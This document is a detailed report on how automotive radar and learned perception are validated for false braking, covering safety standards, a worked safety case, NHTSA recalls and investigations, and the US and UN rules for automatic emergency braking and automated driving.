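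The association also proposes tolerances, which it stresses are not definitive. For an approach to a stationary vehicle, on a dry or wet road, simulated and real power should agree within 3 dB at distances up to 50 metres. By the fourth-power law, a 3 dB error changes the detection range by up to 19 per cent, so a car that the real radar can just detect at 40 metres might first appear in simulation anywhere between 34 and 48 metres. A simulator can therefore meet the tolerance and still wrongly predict whether a vehicle that needs 40 metres to stop will detect the car in time. The required accuracy depends on the margin between detection range and stopping distance in the case being tested.

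The strongest evidence that a simulator is accurate comes from predictions made in advance, because a team can adjust a simulator until it matches existing recordings, just as a network can overfit its training data. The team can use the simulator to predict which of the tunnel cases will fail, then stage some of the predicted failures and some of the predicted passes on a track. If the results match the predictions, the remaining simulated cases deserve more trust, but only for the effects that the track tests included. The simulator must use the same radar firmware and network as the car.

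Standards for testing automotive radar are still being developed. The engineering society IEEE opened a project, P3116, on performance metrics and test methods. According to a proposal for an ISO test standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, a lack of generally accepted methods has held back the technology. Without an agreed test, two suppliers can both advertise a detection range of 250 metres while using different targets, thresholds and detection probabilities. For simulators, an ISO classification of sensor models has reached the final-draft stage. It will help engineers compare kinds of model, but a model's class does not show that its output is accurate.

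## Safety standards and the safety case

Developers use a few published standards and a safety case to decide whether the results of track tests, replay and simulation justify putting the car on the road. In *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the standards body UL Standards & Engagement defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a stated environment.

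### Which standard covers which failure

If a car brakes hard on an empty motorway, the standards that apply depend on the cause. If a cracked solder joint in the radar was responsible, ISO 26262 applies, because it covers faults in electronics and software. If the radar worked as designed but reported a ghost target beside a guard rail, ISO 21448 applies, because it covers performance limits. If the ghost got through because the network had trained on too few guard rails, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also applies. If someone at the roadside deliberately transmitted false echoes, the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 applies, because ISO 21448 excludes attacks, though it does cover accidental interference from other cars' radars.

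Two further documents concern the automated vehicle as a whole. ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing and validating an automated driving system (ADS). UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate the safety case for a vehicle that no human supervises.

| Document | Question | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Can a fault in the electronics or software cause harm? | 2018, under revision |
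| ISO 21448 | Can the system cause harm without any fault? | 2022, under revision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Are the AI component's requirements, data and tests adequate? | 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | How should a developer design and validate a whole ADS? | 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Is the safety argument for the whole vehicle complete and sound? | Third edition, 2023 |

All five are voluntary unless a law, an approval authority or a customer's contract makes them binding. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 are specifications, a lighter form that ISO uses instead of a full international standard when a field is still developing.

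The revision of ISO 26262 is the further advanced of the two. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft of one of the standard's twelve parts, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. The draft still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. For example, if the specification requires the car to brake whenever the radar network is 90 per cent confident of an obstacle, and the network mistakes a sign gantry for an obstacle with that confidence, the car has followed its specification and there is no fault under ISO 26262.

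### Components rated as not safety-relevant

ISO 26262 rates each hazard for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure describes how often the situation arises, and C3 means the people involved can hardly prevent the harm. A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how strict the development methods must be. If no rating is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower total gives QM (quality management), which means ordinary quality processes are enough.

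Hard false braking in motorway traffic might rate S3, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL C. In a level 2 car, the developer can add a simple limiter that caps how hard the radar network can make the car brake. False braking below the cap might rate only S1, E4 and C1. The limiter then has to meet ASIL C, while the network is rated QM.

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), from the chip maker Qualcomm, argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that developers often take QM to mean "harmless" and skip the SOTIF analysis. Their example is a level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature there. The hazard is rated S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. ISO 21448 still requires an evaluation of the remaining risk, because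 severity and controllability are both above zero, and this applies however rare the situation is.

Abbaspour and colleagues read the two standards correctly, but their example does not show how large the risk is. They assume that it exceeds the acceptable limit. Werling and colleagues at BMW do not dispute the main point. They describe a lane-keeping system that has a strict limiter and a QM rating for mild steering errors, and they still set a limit for those errors under ISO 21448, such as one in 1,000 hours.

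The papers differ more on how to organise the work. Abbaspour and colleagues run a separate analysis under each standard and link the results. Werling and colleagues consider this workable up to level 2, where the driver can correct mild errors. From level 3, they want a single analysis of faults and performance limits, because the same perception software has to be robust against both and two parallel processes can leave gaps.

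### False braking in rain under ISO 21448

The following example applies the steps of ISO 21448 to a hypothetical level 4 system that drives on motorways and uses a neural network to process its radar data.

The developer first describes the hazard at the level of the vehicle, leaving the cause open: the car brakes hard with nothing in its way while another car follows. An acceptance criterion then states how much of this risk is tolerable. The 2019 false-alarm example derived such a limit from rear-end collisions, while Werling and colleagues start from injuries. For illustration, they assume that human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. Suppose the developer wants half that rate, and allots one of the remaining 75 injuries to false braking in rain. The rate of such injuries is

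$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = p_{\text{rain}}\;\lambda_{\text{brake}}\;p_{\text{crash}}\;p_{\text{injury}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{brake}}$ is the number of false brakings per hour of rain. If it rains during 5 per cent of driving time, 4 per cent of false brakings cause a crash and 1 per cent of those crashes injure someone severely, the system may brake falsely once in 20,000 hours of rain.

The next step is to look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a performance limit into hazardous behaviour. False braking at a sign gantry, for example, requires both a triggering condition (the gantry) and a performance limit (the radar's poor height measurement). In rain, possible triggering conditions also include truck spray and water on the sensor cover.

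Testing these one at a time can miss the combinations that matter. Werling and colleagues show this with computer-generated data on how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. When they change one factor at a time over 100 runs, the vehicle's orientation appears not to matter, because they vary it only at low speed and it has an effect only at high speed. Testing all 16 combinations of four factors six times each reveals the effect in only 96 runs. Similarly, a team that adds rain to an otherwise easy scene may see no false braking if the radar fails only when rain, a gantry and spray occur together.

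If the risk is too high, the developer changes the design. ISO's options include improving the system, restricting its use and handing control to a person. A better antenna could separate the gantry from the road, and a lower speed in rain would give following drivers more time. The example traffic-jam system in Werling and colleagues' paper avoids the problem by requiring the driver to take over when it rains. But restricting use can also make the target stricter. If human drivers crash less often in dry weather, a system that drives only in dry weather must beat a lower human crash rate.

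Here the developer adds a camera that can overrule the radar. If the radar reports a lasting false obstacle in the lane once every 200 hours of rain, and the camera overrules 99 out of 100 of these reports, the car brakes unnecessarily once every 20,000 hours of rain.

ISO divides the tests that follow into known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The team tests the known ones by staging each triggering condition on a track or in simulation and checking the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and finally the whole car. It searches for unknown ones by driving long distances in varied conditions. The validation target is the amount of this testing that must succeed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of false braking is acceptable, the car must drive for 60,000 hours in rain without braking falsely. If the fleet does not seek out rain, it must drive 1.2 million hours in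 total to accumulate that many rainy ones.

The team then weighs the results and recommends for or against release. After release, it monitors customers' cars and goes back to the analysis if a new triggering condition appears. ISO added this last phase in the 2022 edition.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Engineers can trace a requirement on conventional software to the lines of code that fulfil it, but a trained network has no such lines, so ISO/PAS 8800 extends the trace to the data. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each safety requirement on an AI component needs a two-way link to requirements on its data set. For the limit of one false obstacle in 200 hours of rain, the data requirements might specify how many hours to record in each range of rain rates, and how many gantries, guard rails and trucks throwing up spray the recordings must include. They would also specify how annotators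 label spray, and prevent recordings of the same road from appearing in both the training and test sets.

The specification also calls for a safety analysis of the data set itself, to find gaps that could make the network unsafe. Radar data sets have many such problems. Lidar-based labels omit cars that only the radar detected, annotators treat fallen crates as background, and K-Radar's official split puts frames from the same drive in the training and test sets. Another analysis is meant to find errors in the trained model. For example, Hamilton and Heckman's early captioning model gave the same answers when they replaced the radar data with noise. Feeding the network blank data reveals this fault, which a code review would miss.

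Developers must also reapprove a modified AI system before it returns to service. A network retrained to match new radar firmware therefore needs a new approval.

ISO limits ISO/PAS 8800 to general principles of machine learning, without the details of deep neural networks. Werling and colleagues add that it recommends the same methods at every integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Using the standard also requires an error rate for the network that has already been derived from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. They find ISO 21448 vague on how to derive it.

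### A worked safety case

The claim in this example is that the radar model does not cause unreasonable risk from false braking in rain on motorways. Engineers often draw the argument for such a claim as a tree, with the claim at the top, subclaims below it and evidence at the bottom. The table shows the same structure, with invented evidence and the assumption each subclaim depends on.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption |
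|---|---|---|
| One false braking in 20,000 hours of rain is acceptable | Crash statistics and an injury model | People follow an automated car no more closely than other cars |
| The team knows the main triggering conditions | Expert analysis, track tests in combinations | Conditions missing from the list are rare |
| The radar reports a lasting false obstacle at most once in 200 hours of rain | Two in 1,300 hours of test drives | Customers meet the same rain, roads and traffic as the test cars |
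| The camera overrules at least 99 in 100 | No failure at 300 false obstacles inserted into recordings | The camera works as well where the radar really fails |
| The car slows down or stops in conditions outside those tested | Tests with heavy rain and a dirty sensor | The monitor still works when the radar does not |
| Customers' cars match the tested cars | Version records | Suppliers report every change |

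The radar evidence narrowly meets its target. With two false obstacles in 1,300 hours, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is one false obstacle in about 206 hours.

The camera evidence is weaker than it looks. Showing that the camera rejects 99% of the radar's false obstacles requires testing it on 300 of them without a failure. Real ones occur once in 200 hours of rain, so collecting 300 would take 60,000 hours, exactly as long as testing the whole car. The team instead inserts artificial obstacles into recordings and chooses where they appear. If it places them at random on open road, but the radar's real errors occur under dark, wet gantries, the test is easier for the camera than real traffic.

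The claim is also not enough to show safety, because a radar that never reported anything would satisfy it. The developer needs a second safety case for missed objects, which is harder to make because the camera can override the radar.

### From tested to untested rain

The weakest link is the assumption that customers will meet the same conditions as the test cars. Suppose the car does twice as well as required in the tested conditions, with one false braking in 40,000 hours of rain. Suppose also that 1 per cent of customers' hours in rain are unlike anything in the tests. The claim then remains true only if

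$$\frac{0.99}{40{,}000} + 0.01\,\lambda_{\text{untested}} \le \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

so the car may brake falsely about once in 400 hours in untested rain. That is 100 times as often as in tested rain, which may seem a comfortable margin. But a cloudburst affects both sensors. If the radar reports ten times as many false obstacles and the camera is ten times as likely to accept each one, the margin is gone.

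The team can estimate how much of the rain is untested from its own records, using a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The team sorts the 1,300 test hours by rain rate, road surface, traffic and roadside structures, and counts the combinations that occurred in only one hour. If there are 26, about 2 per cent of future hours (26/1,300) will include a combination the team has not seen. This is twice the share assumed above, and would halve the margin. The estimate covers only the properties the team recorded, so it would miss an increase in false obstacles caused by an unrecorded bumper paint. It also assumes that customers drive on the same mix of roads as the test fleet.

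An engineer who has measured the radar signal loss in rain at 25 mm/h can use physics to calculate it reasonably well at 50 mm/h. There is no comparable way to calculate the network's response to unfamiliar rain, which differed between Bosch's data and K-Radar. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on an expert seminar held in April 2024. The participants concluded that engineers know how conventional hardware and software fail, and therefore what to test, but have no such theory of how learned models fail.

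The developer could narrow the claim to rain below 25 mm/h, but the argument would then depend on the car detecting when the rain reaches that rate, which is hard to do reliably.

### Three views of what would be enough

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022), from Fraunhofer, Continental, Volkswagen and Bosch, accept that a measured error rate alone will seldom be convincing. They propose adding three kinds of evidence: tests for known weaknesses of neural networks, evidence that measures taken during development worked, and evidence that run-time monitors work. In the radar example, the team could add simulated spray to dry recordings and check how much the network's output changes. If it changes little, extrapolating the results to heavier rain becomes more credible, provided the simulated spray resembles real spray.

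Burton and colleagues believe that developers can make a convincing safety case for a learned component, but only if they openly acknowledge its weaknesses and can determine the remaining failure rate with enough confidence. Burton (2023) similarly says in *The Path to Safe Machine Learning for Automotive Applications* that using such components depends on understanding and controlling their uncertainties in the specific application.

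BMW's framework relies more on calculation. Werling and colleagues build a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a probability distribution for each. Rain can then influence radar, camera and braking distance together, so the model does not treat their failures as independent. A computer draws many random situations from the model and calculates the share that end in injury.

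This would expose the cloudburst problem in the example if the team included cloudbursts. In the paper's example of the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated situations give an injury probability with a margin of about 19 per cent either way. That margin covers only random sampling error. If the model left out an important influence, the result would be wrong, but the margin would look just as narrow. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of hazards. They report that BMW's level 3 system is performing within expected norms on the road, but give no figures.

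They also criticise how ISO 26262 treats redundancy. The standard lets a developer meet an ASIL D requirement with two independent ASIL B components, but only if each component fulfils the original requirement alone. Neither a radar network nor a camera network can do this, because each is sometimes wrong. Each must therefore keep the ASIL D rating, even when the two together are far more reliable than either one.

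Brühl and colleagues, whose review covered ghosts and clutter, go further and demand guaranteed failure rates for radar detection. A guaranteed rate would be easy to use in a safety case, but any guarantee has conditions. CFAR, for example, keeps the rate of false detections constant provided the noise around a cell has the same statistics as the noise in it. At the edge of a heavy shower, a cell inside the rain has dry neighbours, so this condition fails and false detections increase. A guarantee for a neural network would also have conditions, and the safety case would still have to show that they hold in rain the team has not tested.

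### When a good document hides weak evidence

A common objection to safety cases is that a well-written one can make weak evidence look strong. Participants in the 2024 seminar warned that missing knowledge can produce unjustified confidence, and that complying with a standard should involve more than ticking off requirements.

Precise numbers can add to this impression. Abbaspour and colleagues derive sample requirements for the software that checks whether the car is on a permitted road. One requires the software to classify at least 99 per cent of cases correctly, and another allows no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the software makes five classifications a second, as a further requirement implies, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, and the 99 per cent limit would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. Abbaspour and colleagues may mean only lasting errors in the ten-hour limit,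 and they present the list only as a proof of concept. But a reviewer who checked only that every requirement had a number would approve both limits.

A weak safety case can also distort how engineers interpret later evidence. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a proposal to treat the safety case as a starting estimate and update it with data from the road. Suppose a developer treats its case as equivalent to 60,000 hours of rain without a false braking, and customers' cars then brake falsely twice in their first 10,000 hours. The $(n+1)/T$ formula of Werling and colleagues gives an estimated rate of 3/70,000, or one in about 23,000 hours, which still meets the limit. If the case provides no evidence, the estimate is 3/10,000, or one in about 3,300 hours, which is six times the limit.

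One reply is independent assessment, in which someone from outside the project can ask for the raw counts, choose where to place the false obstacles in the camera test, or withhold some recordings for their own test. This works only if the assessor has access to the radar supplier's signal processing and understands neural networks as well as safety procedures. An assessor who reads only the finished document can judge its argument but not the measurements behind it.

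Another reply is to state the doubts in the safety case. For each assumption, the table could list the observation that would refute it and an estimate of how likely it is to be false. If the developer puts the chance of each of the six subclaims being false at 5 per cent, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30 per cent. The estimates are subjective, but they show where more testing would help most. In the example, another 1,000 hours of testing in light rain would reduce the doubt about the radar's error rate in those conditions, but that is not the main weakness.

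The seminar participants also favoured safety performance indicators, which are measurements from the road that can contradict a particular subclaim. Suppose 10,000 customers' cars each drive 200 hours a year in automated mode, including 10 hours of rain. At the rates in the safety case, the fleet would brake falsely five times a year and have one resulting crash in five years, so crashes are far too rare to reveal an error in the case quickly. But the radar would report about 500 false obstacles a year, or ten a week, and the cars can automatically record each time the camera overrules the radar. If there are 30 such reports in an average week, the subclaim about the radar is probably false, and the developer can act before anyone is hurt. This indicator misses false obstacles that the camera fails to overrule, so the developer also has to review every case of hard braking.

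## False braking on the road and what regulators require

Much of what the public knows about false braking comes from drivers, who often call it phantom braking. In the United States, they can complain to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. If the complaints form a pattern, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation. It can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, a closer technical study that may lead to a recall.

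### Complaints, investigations and recalls

The largest recent case concerns Honda CR-Vs from 2017 to 2022 and Accords from 2018 to 2022. NHTSA has received 1,294 complaints about needless emergency braking in these cars. Together with Honda's own records, it counts 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Carscoops puts the number of cars at 3 million. In *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of two other Honda models, the Insight and the Passport. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* still listed that analysis as pending in December 2025.

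NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, according to *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, the record that closed the first stage. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks. The agency closed its Tesla investigation with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). Hyundai announced a recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), which NHTSA published.

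| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Reported crashes | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 1,294 | 47 | Engineering analysis opened in 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Engineering analysis opened in January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas | – | 264 | 2 | Engineering analysis opened in December 2024 |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Engineering analysis opened in October 2025 |
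| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall in May 2026 |

The 1,294 reports in the first row are complaints to NHTSA alone, while the 47 crashes also include those known to Honda.

Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate without knowing how many drivers report an event. If each Insight and Passport drove 12,000 km a year for four years, they covered about 14 billion km, and the 475 reports amount to one per 30 million km. But if the cars braked falsely once every 500,000 km, the limit in the earlier ISO example, there were about 28,000 events and drivers reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. Publicity also affects reporting. NHTSA noticed that complaints about Teslas coincided with a recall, the opening of its investigation and news coverage.

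About 7 per cent of the reports on Daimler's trucks involve a crash, compared with 1 per cent for Hyundai and none for Tesla. Drivers are more likely to report false braking that ended in a crash, so these shares probably overstate the danger of a single event. The shares also reflect different kinds of braking. The typical Tesla complaint describes a car losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, until the driver pressed the accelerator. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of its false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph, but the crashes may come from the rare long ones.

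NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard" as one reason for closing the Tesla case, and added that closing it did not rule out a defect. Hyundai recalled its cars after far fewer reports, but four of those reports involved another vehicle hitting the Hyundai from behind.

Honda disputes how much of the braking is a fault. It told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system's limits, and many drivers said dealers had called the braking normal. A known limit can still lead to a recall. In 2015, Toyota recalled cars because a metal gap in a bridge could trigger braking, even though its owner's manual already warned of this.

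### Radar causes and camera causes

In one of the clearest cases involving radar, Toyota's *Defect Information Report* (2015) covers 30,812 Avalons and Lexus saloons whose automatic braking system could mistake a steel joint or plate in the road for an obstacle, depending on the car's angle to the road surface. After another vehicle hit an Avalon from behind, Toyota drove to the site and confirmed that a metal bridge gap had triggered the brakes. Dealers first switched the system off and were to replace its components later.

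Toyota did not recall its other models with the system. It said that they handle differently, have different body dimensions and show no such trend, and that newer versions of the system have a different design. This is field evidence that a radar's false-target rate depends partly on the car it is fitted to.

Ford has had two radar recalls, both involving adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Automotive Fleet reports that the radar in some 2015 F-150 pickups could place a large, highly reflective truck in the wrong lane while the pickup was passing it. In 2024 Ford recalled 209 Escapes because the factory had misaligned the radar. According to the recall summary, *Misaligned cruise control radar module* (2024), the car could then mistake an overhead object for one in its path. Transport Canada warned that the misalignment might also stop emergency braking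 from working properly, so a single fault could cause both false targets and missed objects.

Hyundai traced its problem to the front camera's software, which it had tuned conservatively to detect imminent crashes. The cars braked earlier than their drivers expected when they came close to other vehicles. The software overestimated the danger from real vehicles, and software that uses radar data could make the same mistake. The recall is therefore weak evidence that cameras detect objects that are not there.

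Mazda's recall of 9,914 CX-90s, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-349* (2024), is harder to classify because the filing does not name the sensor. At 10 to 15 mph, the car could mistake a vehicle's reflection in a diagonal metal wall for an approaching object. The geometry matches that of a radar ghost target, but a camera can also pick up a mirror image in shiny metal. Mazda changed the software in June 2023, found the change insufficient and changed it again two months later. It had no reports of the problem from American drivers, so the recall rests on incidents abroad and Mazda's own tests.

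NHTSA has not published a cause for the false braking in the Honda, Volkswagen or Daimler cases. In the Daimler case, three generations of the company's own braking system had similar rates of false-braking claims, while trucks of the same model and year with a competing system, Wabco OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate. The figures do not show whether OnGuard misses more obstacles, and the fleets that chose it may drive on different roads.

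### Tesla without radar

Tesla switched these models from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Karpathy had blamed the radar for slowing cars under bridges, so the change looks like a natural experiment. If radar had caused most of the false braking, complaints should have fallen.

Complaints about unexpected braking in Teslas began to rise in November 2021. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records 354 complaints about an estimated 416,000 cars when the agency opened its investigation the following February. The investigation covered Tesla's cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that a driver must still supervise, but not automatic emergency braking (AEB), which works separately. In closing the case, the agency wrote that some behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone. Many drivers described sunny roads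 with shadows, which also suggests that the cameras were responsible, because a shadow changes a camera image but not a radar echo.

Still, the timing does not prove that removing the radar caused the problem. Tesla had replaced the software along with the sensor, and news coverage encouraged people to complain. Tesla then released two updates aimed at false braking in February and March 2022. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, although these cars still ran without radar. The decline suggests that a camera-only system can improve, unless owners stopped reporting incidents.

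A fair test would compare false brakings per kilometre in cars with and without radar, on the same roads and with similarly mature software. It would also count missed objects. NHTSA's closing document contains no such comparison.

Another NHTSA investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), concerns missed objects and covers about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. The agency is examining whether the system fails to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades its view, and fails to warn the driver. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Radar signals pass through fog and dust, so a working radar might have helped in some of these crashes. Showing that it would have helped would require testing a particular radar and its software in the same scenes, with the same stationary objects and reflections.

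### The American false-activation tests

The United States will require AEB on light vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with a further year for small manufacturers. NHTSA adopted the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024. It covers vehicles of up to 4,536 kg, which excludes Daimler's heavy trucks. The version in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, contains two tests for false braking.

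In the first false-braking test, testers lay a steel plate flat on the track, like those used to cover roadworks. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. The car approaches in daylight at 80 km/h and holds that speed from 5 seconds, or 111 metres, before the plate. They run the test both without manual braking and with the brake applied 1.1 seconds, or about 24 metres, before the plate, hard enough that manual braking alone would slow the car at 0.4 g. In the second test, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart, again with and without manual braking.

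The car fails if its automatic braking adds a peak deceleration of 0.25 g or more to what the driver's braking would produce. It could therefore add 0.24 g for three seconds, taking 25 km/h off its speed, and still pass. The mildest slowdown in the typical Tesla complaints, 10 mph over three seconds, averages only 0.15 g and could also pass if it happened during the test.

The test conditions exclude most of the causes behind the recalls.

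| Trigger | Place in the false-activation tests |
|---|---|
| Steel plate on a flat road | Tested |
| Steel joint on an uneven road or bridge (Toyota) | Excluded, because the track has no dips or undulations |
| Bridge or sign overhead (Ford Escape) | Excluded, because no overhead structures are allowed |
| Metal wall at the roadside (Mazda) | Excluded, because other objects must be at least 7.4 metres from the car's path |
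| Large moving truck in the next lane (Ford F-150) | Untested; the dummies are stationary cars |
| Rain, fog or a dirty sensor | Excluded |

These exclusions make sense for a repeatable test, since a bridge over the track could set off the brakes and spoil the result. But they remove the conditions in which radar most often detects obstacles that aren't there. A network could also learn to recognise the standard plate, just as it can with the standard dummy.

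The tests are also statistically weak. If a car approaches the plate ten times without braking falsely, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its false-braking rate at such plates is below 26 per cent. A driver who crosses one plate a week would want a rate thousands of times lower.

Under the standard, the system must also check itself continuously for malfunctions, including a loss of performance caused solely by an obstruction on a sensor, and warn the driver if it can no longer meet the requirements. A radar that cannot distinguish mud on its cover from an empty road would have trouble complying. The standard gives no test procedure for this requirement.

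Carmakers argue that the standard will cause false braking. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) reports objections from Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen, Bosch and industry associations to the standard's high test speeds. The car must avoid touching a stopped car from any speed up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h with manual braking. At 0.9 g, a car needs 28 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so it has to start braking at least 1.3 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. From 50 km/h, 0.8 seconds is enough. Braking half a second earlier means that the radar has to classify the obstacle from further away, and that the car may brake when the driver could still have steered around it.

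The companies would benefit from an easier rule, but the mechanism they describe is real. The standard has many tests for missed cars and pedestrians but only two scenes for false targets, so a supplier under pressure to pass has reason to lower its threshold. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) granted parts of the industry's petitions that November and corrected a pedestrian test, but the speeds were still in the standard in August 2026.

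### UN Regulation 152

Europe, Japan and many other countries use UN Regulation 152 for AEB in cars and vans. It has track tests for braking in front of cars, pedestrians and cyclists, but false braking is mainly assessed by reviewing the design. The manufacturer must design the system to avoid emergency braking where a driver would see no impending collision. The manufacturer explains its strategy to the approval authority's technical service and supplies evidence, which can come from simulation, a track or the road. The scenarios listed in the regulation include turns at junctions and a bend with a guard rail and a stationary object. If the technical service is not satisfied, it can ask for a demonstration.

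This procedure can cover more situations than the two American scenes, and radar ghosts are likely in the bend. But the regulation sets no maximum rate of false braking, so the result depends on what the assessors ask for and how well they understand the radar. In the EU, AEB for vehicles ahead has been compulsory in all new cars since July 2024, and AEB for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

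### The UN rules for automated driving

Approval of an automated driving system (ADS) has to cover the whole driving task, unlike approval of AEB. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for ADS, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

It adopted two texts because countries approve vehicles in two ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, such as those of the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks these negotiations. Global Technical Regulation 26, based on the document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, is for countries that belong to a separate agreement, including the United States and China. Each of these countries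 must write the regulation into its own law before it is binding there.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the procedure in a United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months. The UN received the draft on 28 July 2026, so the period ends around late January 2027.

The technical regulation sets out four main duties, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises:

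- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning the company's processes for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. Auditors examine these processes as well as the vehicle.
- It writes a safety case showing that the ADS can do the entire driving task safely.
- It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- It monitors the vehicles after sale and reports what it finds to the authorities.

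GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a proposal for last-minute changes, would require manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and where its limits are. A developer whose radar simulator leaves out multipath reflections would have to record that limit, and an assessor could ask for evidence from a track with a guard rail. The proposal would also require a description of how the ADS responds to failures, such as by using redundant or different systems.

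Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the regulation does not prescribe a single performance metric. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted it said that it relies more on safety management, the safety case and reports from the road than on pass-fail tests. This approach suits systems that differ widely in design, and a fixed test would cover automated driving no better than the steel-plate test covers false braking. But it also allows two manufacturers to defend very different rates of false braking, and an authority without radar expertise may not notice that one manufacturer's evidence comes entirely from dry roads.

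### What the rules require of learned perception

The duties apply to the whole vehicle, so they apply to radar indirectly. A UN working document described by GlobalAutoRegs counts sensing and perception as part of the driving task. A safety case for the whole task must therefore cover a radar network that misses pedestrians, although there is no common limit on how many it may miss.

The same working document treats a retrained model as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and have assessed again before sending it to cars as a controlled update. It also rules out learning in the field, so a network cannot change its behaviour as customers drive. An earlier UN paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that an update not significantly modify a certified function unless certification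 resumes.

The Netherlands proposed a different approach in October 2026. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, authorities would check a company's processes for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring models in use. This would avoid the need for special test procedures for AI products and for new approval of every model update.

The Dutch idea has a practical advantage. Developers may retrain a network every few weeks, and an authority that had to approve each version could delay an update that fixes false braking. But a network can still fail even if the process behind it is good. The older interference filter from Graz broke down when interference came from new directions, and an audit of the training procedure might not have caught that. A workable rule could let the company release minor updates itself if each one first passes a test on a fixed set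 of recordings that the authority holds and the developers have never had access to.

Guidance on the evidence manufacturers must supply is still being issued. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a document sent to the forum's November 2026 session covers test environments, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after sale. How much it helps with radar will depend on whether assessors use it to ask for sensor-level results.

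### Approval in the EU, the United States and China

In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, requires an authority to approve a driverless vehicle's automated driving system (ADS) before the vehicle goes on sale. As adopted in 2022, the regulation gives an indicative limit of one death in ten million hours of operation. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death, so manufacturers have to argue from other evidence. The limit covers all causes of death together, and manufacturers decide how much of it to allot to radar errors.

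In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal authority approves the ADS first. No federal standard limits perception errors. NHTSA mainly acts afterwards, using crash reports, complaints, investigations and recalls. At the UN working party's meeting in January 2026, the American representative announced that the country would publish the draft technical regulation for public comment. If the United States adopted it, manufacturers would have to prepare a safety case, but they could still certify their own vehicles.

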